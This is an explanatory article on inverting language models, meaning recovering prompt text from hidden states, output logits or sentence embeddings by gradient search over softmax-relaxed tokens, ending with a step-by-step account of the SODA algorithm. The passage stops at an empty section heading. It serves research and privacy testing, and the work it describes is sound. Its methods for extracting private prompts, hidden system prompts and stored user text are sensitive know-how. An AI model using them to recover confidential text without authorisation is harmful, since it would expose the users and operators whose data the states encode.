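# Recovering text from language-model hidden states with softmax-relaxed tokens and argmax readout

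## Hidden states and the problem of working back to the text

Language model inversion is the task of recovering a text from the numbers that a language model computed from it. The model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and transforms them over a series of layers until it can predict the next word. Companies sometimes store hidden states, or send them from one machine to another, on the assumption that nobody can recover the original words. Inversion tests that assumption. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these models, also use inversion to find out what information a layer retains. If a search can rebuild the prompt from the output of layer 20, then that output still contains the information in the prompt.

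Inversion by search starts with a guess at the text, runs it through the same model, and measures how far the resulting hidden states are from the observed ones. It then changes the guess to shrink that distance, and repeats. The usual way of improving a guess is to adjust it by tiny amounts, which isn't possible when the guess is made of whole words.

### One prompt through the model

*Sentence Representation with Language Models*, an online write-up of inversion experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), uses the prompt "The sky is blue." as a test case. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and this prompt becomes five of them: "The", "sky", "is", "blue" and the full stop. Each token's integer ID is its position in the vocabulary.

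Phuong and Hutter (2022) give the remaining steps as pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. The model has an embedding matrix, a table with a vector for each token. In the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers. The model looks up the vectors for the five IDs and adds to each a second vector that encodes its position, because otherwise it would ignore the order of the words. The result is a grid of five rows and 768 columns.

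That grid then passes through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on others. The model computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it might draw on, then scores how well the query matches each key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the average to the current row. A small neural network then processes each row separately and adds its own result. The rows a layer outputs are its hidden states, one per token position.

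After the last layer, the model multiplies each row by another matrix to get a score, called an output logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. To predict what follows "The sky is blue.", the model needs only the logits at the full stop. Newer models have much the same design at a larger scale. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per position and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*).

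GPT-2 and Llama are decoder-only transformers, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Before the softmax, the model sets the score to minus infinity wherever a position would attend to a later one, which gives the later position a weight of zero. Phuong and Hutter point out that the outputs at positions 1 to t therefore depend only on the inputs at positions 1 to t. This holds at every layer because each layer applies the same mask. If "blue" in the example becomes "grey", the rows for "The", "sky" and "is" stay the same at every layer, and only the last two rows change.

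### Inversion as a search

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, write H(x) for the grid of hidden states that a prompt x produces at the chosen layer. Given an observed H(x), inversion looks for the candidate x′ whose own grid comes closest:

x̂ = argmin over x′ of ‖H(x′) − H(x)‖²

The double bars stand for ordinary distance, computed by subtracting one grid from the other, squaring every difference and adding up the squares. Some researchers average the squares instead, or compare the angle between vectors. The true prompt brings the distance to zero, apart from rounding error, because the model always computes the same states from the same text. In principle, it is the only prompt that does so. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard conditions, different prompts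 almost surely produce different states.

The same formula comes from work on images. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) started from random noise and used gradient descent to adjust the pixels until a vision network's internal representation of the noise matched that of a target photograph. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the distance between the two representations changes as each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, so each step can adjust every pixel at once to reduce that distance. They also added a penalty on images unlike natural ones, with extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Several layers retained photographically accurate information. From near the top of the network, they recovered five visibly different images whose representations there were practically the same.

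Unlike a pixel, a token ID cannot take intermediate values. GPT-2's embedding matrix has entries for tokens 318 and 319 but none for 318.01, so one cannot measure the effect of a small change in the ID. Moving by a whole step does not help either, because the numbering is arbitrary and neighbouring IDs can belong to unrelated words. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* concludes that gradient descent has to work on some continuous quantity, which is converted back to tokens afterwards.

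Two natural candidates for that quantity are the embedding vector, which consists of real numbers, and a list of weights over the vocabulary. The second comes from writing the embedding lookup as a multiplication. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes each token as a list of 50,257 numbers, all zero except for a one at the token's position. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding vector. The softmax relaxation, which *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) applied to text, replaces this list with weights spread over the whole vocabulary.

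Trying every possible prompt instead of using gradients is infeasible even for ten tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible ten-token sequences. A machine that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 10^20 times the age of the universe. Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open-weight models, has 151,643 tokens, which raises the count to about 6 × 10^51.

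### Four targets

Published recovery rates start from different observations, and a rate for one kind says little about another.

The hidden states at every position of a layer are the most informative target. For "The sky is blue." in GPT-2, they form a grid of five rows, one per token, so the number of rows reveals the length of the prompt. Because of the causal mask, a search can also identify the first token from the first row before moving to the second. Ten positions then require at most 10 × 50,257 trials, about half a million, instead of 10^47. Several parties could hold such a grid. In collaborative inference, different machines run different layers of a model, and whoever runs the later layers receives the states from the earlier ones. Dong and colleagues add outside safety auditors, who monitor hidden states for signs of factual errors or attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues mention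 a leaked key-value cache, where a server stores attention vectors for each position to avoid recomputing them.

Recovering the text from the last position's state alone is much harder. In GPT-2, that state has 768 numbers regardless of prompt length, and the searcher can no longer check one token at a time. The uniqueness proof of Nikolaou and colleagues covers this single vector too, but their recovery algorithm needs the states at all positions. They leave an efficient method for the last state to future work. Users of an API that returns only the final vector would face this harder problem.

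A pooled sentence embedding is one vector that stands for a whole text, usually so that a search engine can find texts of similar meaning. Song and Raghunathan give two common ways to make one, either averaging the hidden states over all positions or keeping the last one. The second method yields a last-position hidden state, though typically from a model trained to place similar sentences close together. Averaging mixes all the tokens into one vector, so no part of it belongs to a particular word. These vectors are stored in commercial vector databases, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) also lists memory caches, traffic between services and stolen storage as places where an attacker might get them. The best-known attack, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), trains a second network to guess the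 text and then correct its guesses, rather than searching by gradient.

Of a language model's internal values, customers of a service come closest to seeing the output logits. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes two observers of a model's outputs: the last machine in a shared inference chain, which sees a single output, and the user of a web service with a hidden system prompt, who can collect many. GPT-2 computes all 50,257 logits at each position from one row of 768 numbers, so the logits cannot hold more information about the prompt than that row does, but they still hold a good deal. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one early word in each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the next-token probabilities. Far from the swap, the most likely next tokens barely changed, but the probabilities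 of unlikely tokens still differed in their exact digits. Their trained network recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama-2's probabilities. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, raised exact recovery on one test set from 17% to 60% by using the probabilities from several successive output tokens.

Skapars and colleagues tried to recover ten-token inputs to the smallest GPT-2 from the logits for a single output token, and recovered 0.2% exactly. With the same model and input length, Słowikowski and Majewski used the last-layer states at every position and recovered 97.5% in their most thorough setting. They used web text, which is easier to recover than the random tokens in the first experiment, but most of the gap probably comes from using those states instead of one token's logits.

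Gradient search also needs the model's weights, tokenizer and embedding matrix, whichever target it works from, because it runs candidates through the network and carries the error back to the input. For open-weight models, anyone can download these. In some collaborative systems every server has the full weights, but an auditor may receive hidden states from a model that stays private. Dong and colleagues suggest checking whether the private model descends from a public one and, if so, using the public one for the search. Otherwise, the attacker can train an inversion network on examples, as the attacks on pooled embeddings do.

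### Measures of success

Exact match is the share of prompts in which every token is recovered in the correct position. Token accuracy, which Skapars and colleagues call partial match, is the share of positions with the correct token. Token F1 ignores order. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of recovered tokens that occur in the original, and recall, the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction. Semantic similarity compares meaning, usually by the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the two texts.

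Three reconstructions of "The sky is blue." show where the token measures give different results. The first is output from an experiment in *Sentence Representation with Language Models* on two layers of an untrained GPT-2, and the other two are invented.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token accuracy | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is tragedies. | no | 80% | 80% |
| The sky looks blue. | no | 80% | 80% |
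| blue is The sky. | no | 20% | 100% |

Only semantic similarity would separate the first row from the second, but even a failed recovery can score well above zero. In one comparison by Skapars and colleagues, a method that put essentially no token in its right place still scored 61.5 out of 100. Scores can also be high when many copies are imperfect. Elaasar and Lopes measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token in context, and got more than 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose they tried. Exact match never rose above 47.4%, even though they ignored capitals and stray spaces. In the embedding experiments of Morris and colleagues, a wider search over candidate corrections raised exact match from 40.6% to 92%, while token F1 rose only from 97 to 99 and cosine similarity stayed at 0.99.

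Exact match increasingly understates recovery as prompts grow. If a method gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, it recovers about 90% of ten-token prompts in full, 37% of hundred-token prompts, and practically none with thousands of tokens. Dong and colleagues rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3 with a token F1 of 86.88, yet exact match across their long prompts was zero. F1 probably overstates recovery at that length, since common words such as "the" match wherever they appear. Token accuracy avoids both problems when the number of token positions is known, as it is when the target is a full grid of hidden states.

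## Replacing each token with a softmax distribution over the vocabulary

Song and Raghunathan used the softmax relaxation, with its weights over the whole vocabulary, to invert text embeddings. In *Decoding as Continuous Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Hoang, Haffari and Cohn had already used it to search for translations. They represented each word of the translation as a probability distribution and gave the model the average word vector under that distribution. They then adjusted the distributions until the model gave the translation a high probability, and finally chose the most probable word at each position. Inversion follows much the same procedure, except that the soft input has to reproduce an observed vector.

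### The search step by step

The search fixes the number of token positions in advance and gives each position a list of token logits z, with one real number per vocabulary item. For ten positions in GPT-2 that makes 502,570 adjustable numbers, about 65 times as many as ten embedding vectors contain. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. Divide the token logits at each position by the temperature T and apply the softmax, which gives the weights p = softmax(z/T).
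2. Multiply the weights by the embedding matrix E. The result, v = Eᵀp, is the soft embedding: the average of all token embeddings, weighted by p.
3. Run the soft embeddings through the model and measure the squared distance between its output and the target.
4. Backpropagate the error through the model to the token logits, leaving the model's own weights fixed.
5. Change each token logit slightly in the direction that reduces the distance.

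When the distance stops falling, the argmax readout takes the highest-scoring token at each position. Using z or p gives the same tokens, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits.

To illustrate the effect of the temperature T, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights. At T = 0.1, dividing the logits by T gives 20, 10 and 0, so the softmax puts almost all the weight on A.

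| Temperature | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

A softmax with finite logits never puts all its weight on one token. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a program that picks actions through a softmax settles on a single action only if its parameters go to infinity. Lowering the temperature lets a smaller gap between logits produce a nearly one-hot input. With GPT-2's vocabulary at T = 1, the leading logit must exceed all the others by about 15.4 for its token to get 99% of the weight. At T = 0.05, the value Song and Raghunathan chose, a lead of 0.77 is enough.

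### The first results on sentence embeddings

Song and Raghunathan tested the method on pooled sentence embeddings. They trained two encoders, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word) and a three-layer transformer, on 40 million sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of 14,000 books. They also used two public twelve-layer models, BERT and ALBERT, and averaged the hidden states over all positions. The targets were 100,000 BookCorpus sentences that the two encoders they trained had not seen. The aim was to recover the words in any order, so the scores below are F1 scores out of 100 for the set of words.

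| Encoder | Softmax search | Linear map and sparse coding | Trained inversion network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.7 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Three-layer transformer | 35.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| BERT | 0.9 | 49.7 | 59.8 |
| ALBERT | 3.1 | 62.3 | 74.3 |

The plain softmax search recovered over half the words from the LSTM and almost none from BERT. Song and Raghunathan suggest that the upper layers of a deep model are too abstract, so the search ends at synonyms or related words.

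The attacker first runs many ordinary sentences through the model and records the final embedding and the output of a lower layer for each. A least-squares fit to these pairs gives a linear map M from the final embedding to the lower layer's output. The attacker then applies M to the observed embedding and searches for an input whose lower-layer output matches the resulting estimate, which is easier than matching the final embedding directly.

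The lowest possible target is the plain average of the sentence's word vectors, and for this case they replaced the softmax with sparse coding. A ten-word sentence with no repeated words has an average to which each word contributes one tenth of its vector. The search therefore needs only one list z for the whole sentence, ideally with 0.1 at ten entries and zero everywhere else:

minimise ‖Eᵀz − M(observed embedding)‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z), with every entry at least 0

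The second term, with λ set to 0.1, pushes unneeded entries to zero. After each gradient step, the algorithm also resets negative entries to zero. At the end, it returns every word whose entry exceeds 0.01. It cannot recover word order because averaging discards it.

The second column of the table changes both the search method and the target, so the jump from 0.9 to 49.7 on BERT doesn't show how much the linear map contributed. The map also depends on outside data. The scores in the table come from a map fitted to 200,000 other BookCorpus sentences, and they fell by two to seven points when the map was fitted to 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead. The last column gives the scores of a network trained to predict the words from the embedding, without access to the encoder's weights. It beat both searches on every encoder except the three-layer transformer. So in 2020, knowing a deep encoder's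 weights gave no advantage to an attacker who relied on the softmax relaxation.

### The gradient and the tokens it leaves behind

A property of the softmax gradient causes problems at any depth. At a single position, let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the soft embedding v. In GPT-2, g has 768 numbers, one per coordinate of v. Because v is the sum of the token embeddings vⱼ weighted by pⱼ, increasing pⱼ changes the loss at the rate g·vⱼ.

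A change in one logit alters every weight, because the weights must still add up to one:

∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = (1/T) pᵢ (1 − pᵢ), and ∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = −(1/T) pᵢ pⱼ for every other token j

Multiplying each of these by g·vⱼ and adding them up over the vocabulary gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = (1/T) pᵢ (g·vᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ g·vⱼ) = (1/T) pᵢ (g·vᵢ − g·v)

The bracket equals g·(vᵢ − v), which estimates how much the loss would change if the soft embedding moved all the way to token i. When this estimate is negative, gradient descent raises the token's logit. But the formula multiplies the estimate by pᵢ, the token's current weight, so the logit of a promising token with little weight barely changes.

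In the three-token example, suppose that g·vᵢ is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, so that C would reduce the loss most. At T = 1 the average g·v is 0.575, and the gradients are 0.283 for A, −0.141 for B and −0.142 for C. Descent raises the logits of B and C at almost the same rate, although by the same estimate a move to C would reduce the loss almost three times as much. At T = 0.1 the gradient for C shrinks to −0.00000004, which is more than three million times smaller than at T = 1 and about 11,000 times smaller than the gradient for B at T = 0.1. Descent then barely raises C's logit, even though C is still the best choice.

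Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed the same formula in reinforcement learning, where a reward rᵢ replaces g·vᵢ and the program tries to maximise the expected reward. In one of their examples, the best option has a reward of 5 and the two others have a reward of 4. If the best option's probability is 0.002, the expected reward is almost 1 below the maximum, yet the length of the gradient is below 0.003. A small gradient therefore doesn't show that the search is close to a solution.

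A gradient step can even lower the weight of the best option. If three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39, the step raises the first logit but raises the second about 45 times as much, so the first option's weight falls. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this pattern a "gravity well", in which the search moves towards a wrong option and then moves only slowly towards the right one.

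Equal weights are the safest place to start. If all the token logits are zero, pᵢ is the same for every token, and the first gradient ranks the tokens only by g·vᵢ. Mei and colleagues proved that from such a start the probability of the best option rises at every step. They also proved that the shortfall after t steps is at most 5K²/t, where K is the number of options. This bound is of little use for a vocabulary, because with 50,257 options it takes more than a trillion steps to fall below 0.01. It describes the worst case, however, and real searches can be much faster.

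Inversion is also harder than their problem in one respect, because g changes at every step as the soft tokens at other positions change, while their rewards stay fixed. A token that seems wrong early on may prove right once its neighbours have settled, but by then its weight may be close to zero. Adam, the optimiser that Song and Raghunathan used, partly offsets this by dividing each logit's gradient by its recent size. Skapars and colleagues use the same relaxation, and also start from zero logits and pull them back towards zero at every step.

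### Soft embeddings and free vectors

Because the weights are never negative and add up to one, a soft embedding lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three tokens in a plane, the hull is a triangle. Equal weights put the soft embedding at its centre, and one-hot weights put it at a corner. A search over free embedding vectors can end anywhere in the space, including outside the hull.

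Free vectors can be far from any word embedding in the vocabulary. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised free vectors to activate chosen neurons in a network trained on image captions. The average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors and the nearest real word's embedding was only 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

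Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022), in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, compared both kinds of search on a different task, recovering training data, which is the main sense of "model inversion" in the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024). They planted sentences, such as "my pin code is" followed by random digits, in the training data of a model that classifies spoken commands. The attacker knew the opening words and the correct labels, and looked for the digits that minimised the trained model's prediction error. Searching over free vectors and rounding each one to the nearest word did about as well as random guessing. The softmax relaxation, with a temperature that fell exponentially, recovered the full four-digit code in 40% of trials when the sentence appeared 500 times in the training data, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance for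 a random guess.

These conditions favoured the softmax because the search chose among ten digits, or twelve colour names in another version, so no token started with a tiny weight. Each figure comes from ten trials, and the 40% is the best result over several numbers of repetitions. When Parikh and colleagues trained the model with dropout, early stopping and an extra character-level input, the attack did no better than chance.

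Free vectors do work on some targets. Słowikowski and Majewski used them to reach their high recovery rates on full grids of hidden states. Many inputs can produce a given neuron activation or class label, and most of them are far from any word. A full grid of hidden states constrains the vectors much more tightly, so a search that fits it well is less likely to end up far from any word.

Even inside the hull, a soft embedding may be far from every token's embedding. The midpoint between two token embeddings, for example, lies in the hull but corresponds to no token. If the two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, the midpoint has only 71% of that length, so the model receives an input unlike any in its training data. Very different weights can also produce the same soft embedding, because GPT-2 has 50,256 independent weights per position but only 768 embedding coordinates.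 A token's embedding has a unique set of weights only if it is a corner of the hull. Otherwise, a mixture of other tokens could reproduce it.

Token distributions have a clear practical advantage over free vectors, which are meaningful only in one model's embedding space, in that they aren't tied to a single model. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) feeds the same softmax distribution to two models that share a vocabulary by multiplying it by each model's own embedding matrix. An inversion search could use this to have a second language model score how fluent the soft text is.

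### Variants of the relaxation

Several other methods search over lists of weights, with one weight for each token in the vocabulary. In the table, sᵢ is g·vᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight of token i, and η is the step size. The simplex is the set of lists whose weights are non-negative and add up to one.

| Variant | Formula |
|---|---|
| Softmax | p = softmax(z/T) |
| Gumbel-softmax | p = softmax((z + G)/T), with new random numbers G at each step |
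| Straight-through | one-hot(argmax p) in the forward pass, the gradient of p in the backward pass |
| Projection onto the simplex | new p = the point of the simplex nearest to p − ηs |
| Exponentiated gradient | new pᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−ηsᵢ), divided by the sum over all tokens |
| Entropy penalty | loss + λ · entropy(p) |
| No softmax | v = Eᵀx, where x can be any list of real numbers |

**Gumbel-softmax.** Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced this variant in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* to train networks that make random discrete choices. Each random number is G = −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the chance that a token has the highest value of z + G equals its softmax weight at T = 1, whatever temperature the search uses. In the three-token example at T = 0.1, token C therefore still comes first in 9% of draws, whereas the ordinary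 softmax gives it two billionths of the weight. The noise lets such tokens come first in some draws, while the low temperature keeps most draws close to one-hot. But a token whose logit has fallen 20 behind would come first only about once in 500 million draws, which is too rare for the noise to help.

The noise also makes the gradients less reliable. Jang and colleagues found that low temperatures give nearly discrete samples but gradients that vary widely from draw to draw, while high temperatures give smoother samples and steadier gradients. They recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero. In some of their experiments the temperature never went below 0.5, ten times what Song and Raghunathan used without noise.

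Poerner and colleagues compared four of these options on 160 neurons: free vectors, lists with no softmax, the softmax and the Gumbel-softmax. Only the Gumbel-softmax found five-word inputs that activated the neurons more strongly than the best phrases in a large collection of captions. For one food-related neuron, the best caption phrase, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", gave an activation of 48.44, while the Gumbel-softmax found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which gave 64.46. The researchers suspected that the plain softmax ended in smooth mixtures unlike real input. However, their softmax formula has no temperature, while their Gumbel-softmax lowered the temperature during optimization, so the result could be due as much to the falling temperature as to the noise.

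Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, applied the Gumbel-softmax to transformers to find altered texts that a classifier mislabels. Their attack cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. After the search, they sampled texts from the resulting distribution until one fooled the classifier. This sampling suits a task with many acceptable answers, but inversion has only one. Skapars and colleagues report that a method that swaps whole tokens outperformed Guo and colleagues' method in trojan detection, which they consider similar to inversion.

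The **straight-through** variant gives the model a real token, not a mixture, on every forward pass. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) writes the input as one-hot(argmax p) − p + p and treats the subtracted p as a constant. The two copies of p cancel, leaving the one-hot vector, but the gradient still flows through the added p. This gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different function from the one the model computed. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), lowering the backward-pass temperature in the Gumbel version reduces this bias but increases the variance.

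Exponentiated gradient and projection both adjust the weights directly, so they avoid the factor pᵢ in the softmax gradient. Hoang and colleagues used exponentiated gradient alongside the softmax. At T = 1, it is equivalent to subtracting ηsᵢ from each token's logit, however small the token's weight.

In the example, the weights at T = 0.1 give A almost everything and C two billionths. From there, with a step size of 0.5, the softmax gradient raises C's logit by about 0.00000002. Exponentiated gradient multiplies the ratio of C to A by 2.7 per step, so C draws level with A after 20 steps if s stays the same. Projection raises C to a weight of one half in a single step.

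*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) argues against projection because it measures closeness by straight-line distance, which suits probability distributions badly near the boundary of the simplex, where many tokens should have almost no weight. The objection comes from choosing a distribution from which to sample the next word, where small differences between small probabilities matter. It is weaker for inversion, because the correct answer is a corner of the simplex. A more practical danger is that projection can completely replace the leading token because of a single gradient, which may be misleading while the other positions are still mixtures.

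Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its weight. It is zero for a one-hot distribution and, with natural logarithms, about 10.8 for equal weights over GPT-2's vocabulary. Adding entropy to the loss pushes the search towards a single token at each position, and subtracting it keeps the weight spread out. Hoang and colleagues describe exponentiated gradient as favouring the most spread-out solution among those that fit, which amounts to subtracting entropy. Mei and colleagues proved that rewarding entropy makes the error in softmax search shrink exponentially, instead of in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the search then converges to a distribution that still gives every option some weight. For inversion, this suggests rewarding entropy early, while alternatives are still useful, and penalising it near the end. Penalising it from the start would favour whichever token had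 the most weight early on, much as a low temperature does.

The online write-up *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* omits the softmax and leaves the weights unconstrained. It gives each position a list x of 50,257 numbers, multiplies the list by GPT-2's embedding matrix, and runs gradient descent on x. For the prompt "This is a prompt sentence" and a single trained layer, the best readout began with "precarious" and contained none of the prompt's words. Even with the vocabulary limited to about twenty words, the result was "This some by small is".

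The write-up notes that the embedding matrix maps 50,257 numbers to only 768, so many different lists give the same vector. The random starting values make this worse. The gradient with respect to x has entries g·vᵢ, so every update is a combination of the embedding matrix's 768 columns. In the other 49,489 dimensions, x never changes from its initial values, which are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the write-up's conversion of a real token's embedding back into such a list, the entry for the correct token is only about 0.01. The argmax readout is therefore likely to pick out the noise even if the search has found the right embedding.

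The published outputs partly support this explanation. "Windshield", "Genie" and "Carroll" appear in the results for both the small trained GPT-2 and a much larger untrained one. The two models have different weights, so the likely cause is a shared set of random starting values. The trained version of the larger model produced other words, so the starting values may not explain everything. Starting from zeros would remove this fault but would not restore the convex hull constraint. An unrestricted x can produce any vector in the embedding space, so the method is equivalent to searching over free embedding vectors in different coordinates.

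## Why the softmax search stalls and what makes it converge

The softmax search can fail completely on a modern language model. Dong and colleagues ran it on the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline for their own attacks, under the name Token Selection. On deeper layers, the search stopped improving and produced unreadable text. Even at the first layer, the recovered texts shared no tokens with the prompts.

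### Token Selection on Llama

For each position, Token Selection adjusts 128,000 logits, one per token in Llama-3's vocabulary. By default, Dong and colleagues ran their searches for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. All the logits started at the same value, so every token began with equal weight. Dong and colleagues also tried other settings, without success.

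Another test used the second layer's output from Llama-2-7B for 479 instruction prompts of up to 63 tokens. Exact match and token F1 were both zero. The loss settled at about 0.01, and changing the learning rate did not lower it. A search over free embedding vectors recovered 52.6% of the prompts exactly from the same layer, so the hidden states contained the text that the softmax search failed to find.

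Dong and colleagues blame local minima, points where every small change raises the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. They link the problem to the size of the search, which has more than 120,000 variables per token in Llama-3, compared with about 4,000 in one of their own methods. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Token Selection also failed on Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, while Skapars and colleagues got a softmax search to work with vocabularies of 50,257 and 151,936 tokens.

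A loss that has stopped falling may also have reached a plateau, where a way down exists but the gradient is too small to follow it at a useful speed. The softmax gradient creates such plateaus because it multiplies each token's estimated benefit by the token's current weight. In reinforcement learning, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that gradient ascent on a softmax can remain at least 0.9 below the best reward for a number of steps proportional to the number of options. Mei (2026) explains in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that a wrong option with nearly all the weight can reinforce itself. Options that are even worse pull down the average reward, so the wrong option stays above average and its logit keeps rising.

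Random noise in the gradient doesn't solve this either. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) points out that the usual gradient estimate has almost no noise once one option dominates, so noise cannot push the search away from that option. It proposes an estimator that stays noisy even then.

These results assume fixed rewards and ordinary gradient steps. AdamW, like Adam, rescales gradients, so a small gradient should not be enough to stop it, but it also adds a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. With equal weights over 128,000 tokens, the gradient of each logit contains the factor 1/128,000. If the rest of the formula, (g·vᵢ − g·v)/T, is below about 0.001, the gradient is smaller than the constant and AdamW no longer brings the step up to full size.

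The learning rate may also have been an obstacle. AdamW moves a logit by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a temperature of 1, a token's logit needs a lead of about 16.4 over all the others to get 99% of the weight in Llama-3's vocabulary. At 0.0005 per step, that takes at least 16,000 steps, even if the right token's logit rises and every other logit falls at every step. At a lower temperature, a much smaller lead would be enough. These calculations don't prove what went wrong on Llama, but a score of zero on all 479 prompts is reason to suspect the settings as much as the relaxation itself.

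### The SODA algorithm

Skapars and colleagues' method is called SODA, short for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam. Its target is a list of output logits, not hidden states. They developed it mainly on TinyStories-33M, a very small language model that writes children's stories and has the same vocabulary size as GPT-2. With their settings for that model, SODA works as follows:

1. Set every token logit z to zero, along with two running averages, m and u.
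2. Compute the weights softmax(z/0.05), run the resulting soft embeddings through the model, and measure the distance between the model's output logits and the target.
3. Backpropagate to get d, the gradient of that distance with respect to the token logits.
4. Update the averages: m ← 0.9m + 0.1d and u ← 0.995u + 0.005d².
5. Change the token logits: z ← z − 0.065 · m/(√u + 10⁻⁸).
6. Shrink them by a tenth: z ← 0.9z.
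7. Take the highest-scoring token at each position and run these real tokens through the model. If they reproduce the target, stop and return them.
8. Every 50 steps, reset m and u to zero. Every 1,500 steps, also replace z with small random numbers.
9. Go back to step 2, for up to 100,000 steps in total.

The **zero start** cannot explain why SODA does better than Token Selection, which also began with equal weights.

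The **temperature** of 0.05 makes it harder for tokens that fall behind to recover, because it multiplies every gap between logits by 20. A token whose logit is 1.5 below the leader's has only about 10⁻¹³ of the leader's weight. But the low temperature also brings the soft input close to real tokens early in the search. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared four temperatures from 0.1 to 2 in a search for prompts that make an image generator reproduce its training pictures, and the highest worked best. A soft mixture may be good enough to reproduce a picture, whereas SODA has to find the original tokens.

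With a steady gradient, Adam changes the logit of a low-weight token as fast as that of a high-weight one. But if the gradient is far below 10⁻⁸, the constant in step 5 dominates the denominator and the logit hardly moves. The logit also moves slowly if its gradient was once large and has since collapsed, because the old values still dominate u. After a millionfold drop, the old values take about 5,500 steps to fade enough for the logit to move at full speed again.

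The **decay** in step 6 deals with the first case. The token whose logit is 1.5 below the leader's has a gradient of about 10⁻¹², so Adam moves it at less than a ten-thousandth of the normal speed. Decay shrinks all the logits and therefore the gaps between them. After fifteen steps of decay alone, the gap is 0.31 and the token has 0.2% of the leader's weight, so its gradient affects the update again. The leader stays ahead only if new gradients keep supporting it.

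Decay returns most token logits to nearly zero, and Skapars and colleagues' poster for the paper describes it as a way to encourage sparsity. But it makes the softmax weights less sparse, because equal logits give equal weights. Decay also limits how large the logits can grow. A logit that gets the same push at every step levels off below 2, which is still enough for a nearly one-hot input at this temperature. By comparison, AdamW with PyTorch's default decay and Dong and colleagues' learning rate would shrink the logits by only 0.0005% per step.

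The resets every 50 steps deal with the second case. Once u is zero, the old gradients no longer hold a token back. Clearing m also removes the momentum that would keep the search moving in its old direction. The less frequent resets replace the token logits themselves, which restarts the search in case it is stuck in a local minimum. In 100,000 steps, SODA makes 67 attempts from different starting points.

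Standard Adam includes a **bias correction** to compensate for both averages starting at zero, but SODA omits it. With a constant gradient, the correction would keep every step at the nominal size of 0.065. Without it, the first step after a reset is 1.4 times that size, the twelfth is about 3 times, and the fiftieth is 2.1 times. The next reset then repeats this pattern.

The argmax check in step 7 is necessary because the soft input may never become exactly one-hot, and decay constantly pulls it back towards equal weights. The search can pass through the right answer while the soft loss is still well above zero. Checking the rounded tokens takes one more run of the model per step, but ensures that SODA stops only at a text it has tested.

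### What each part contributes

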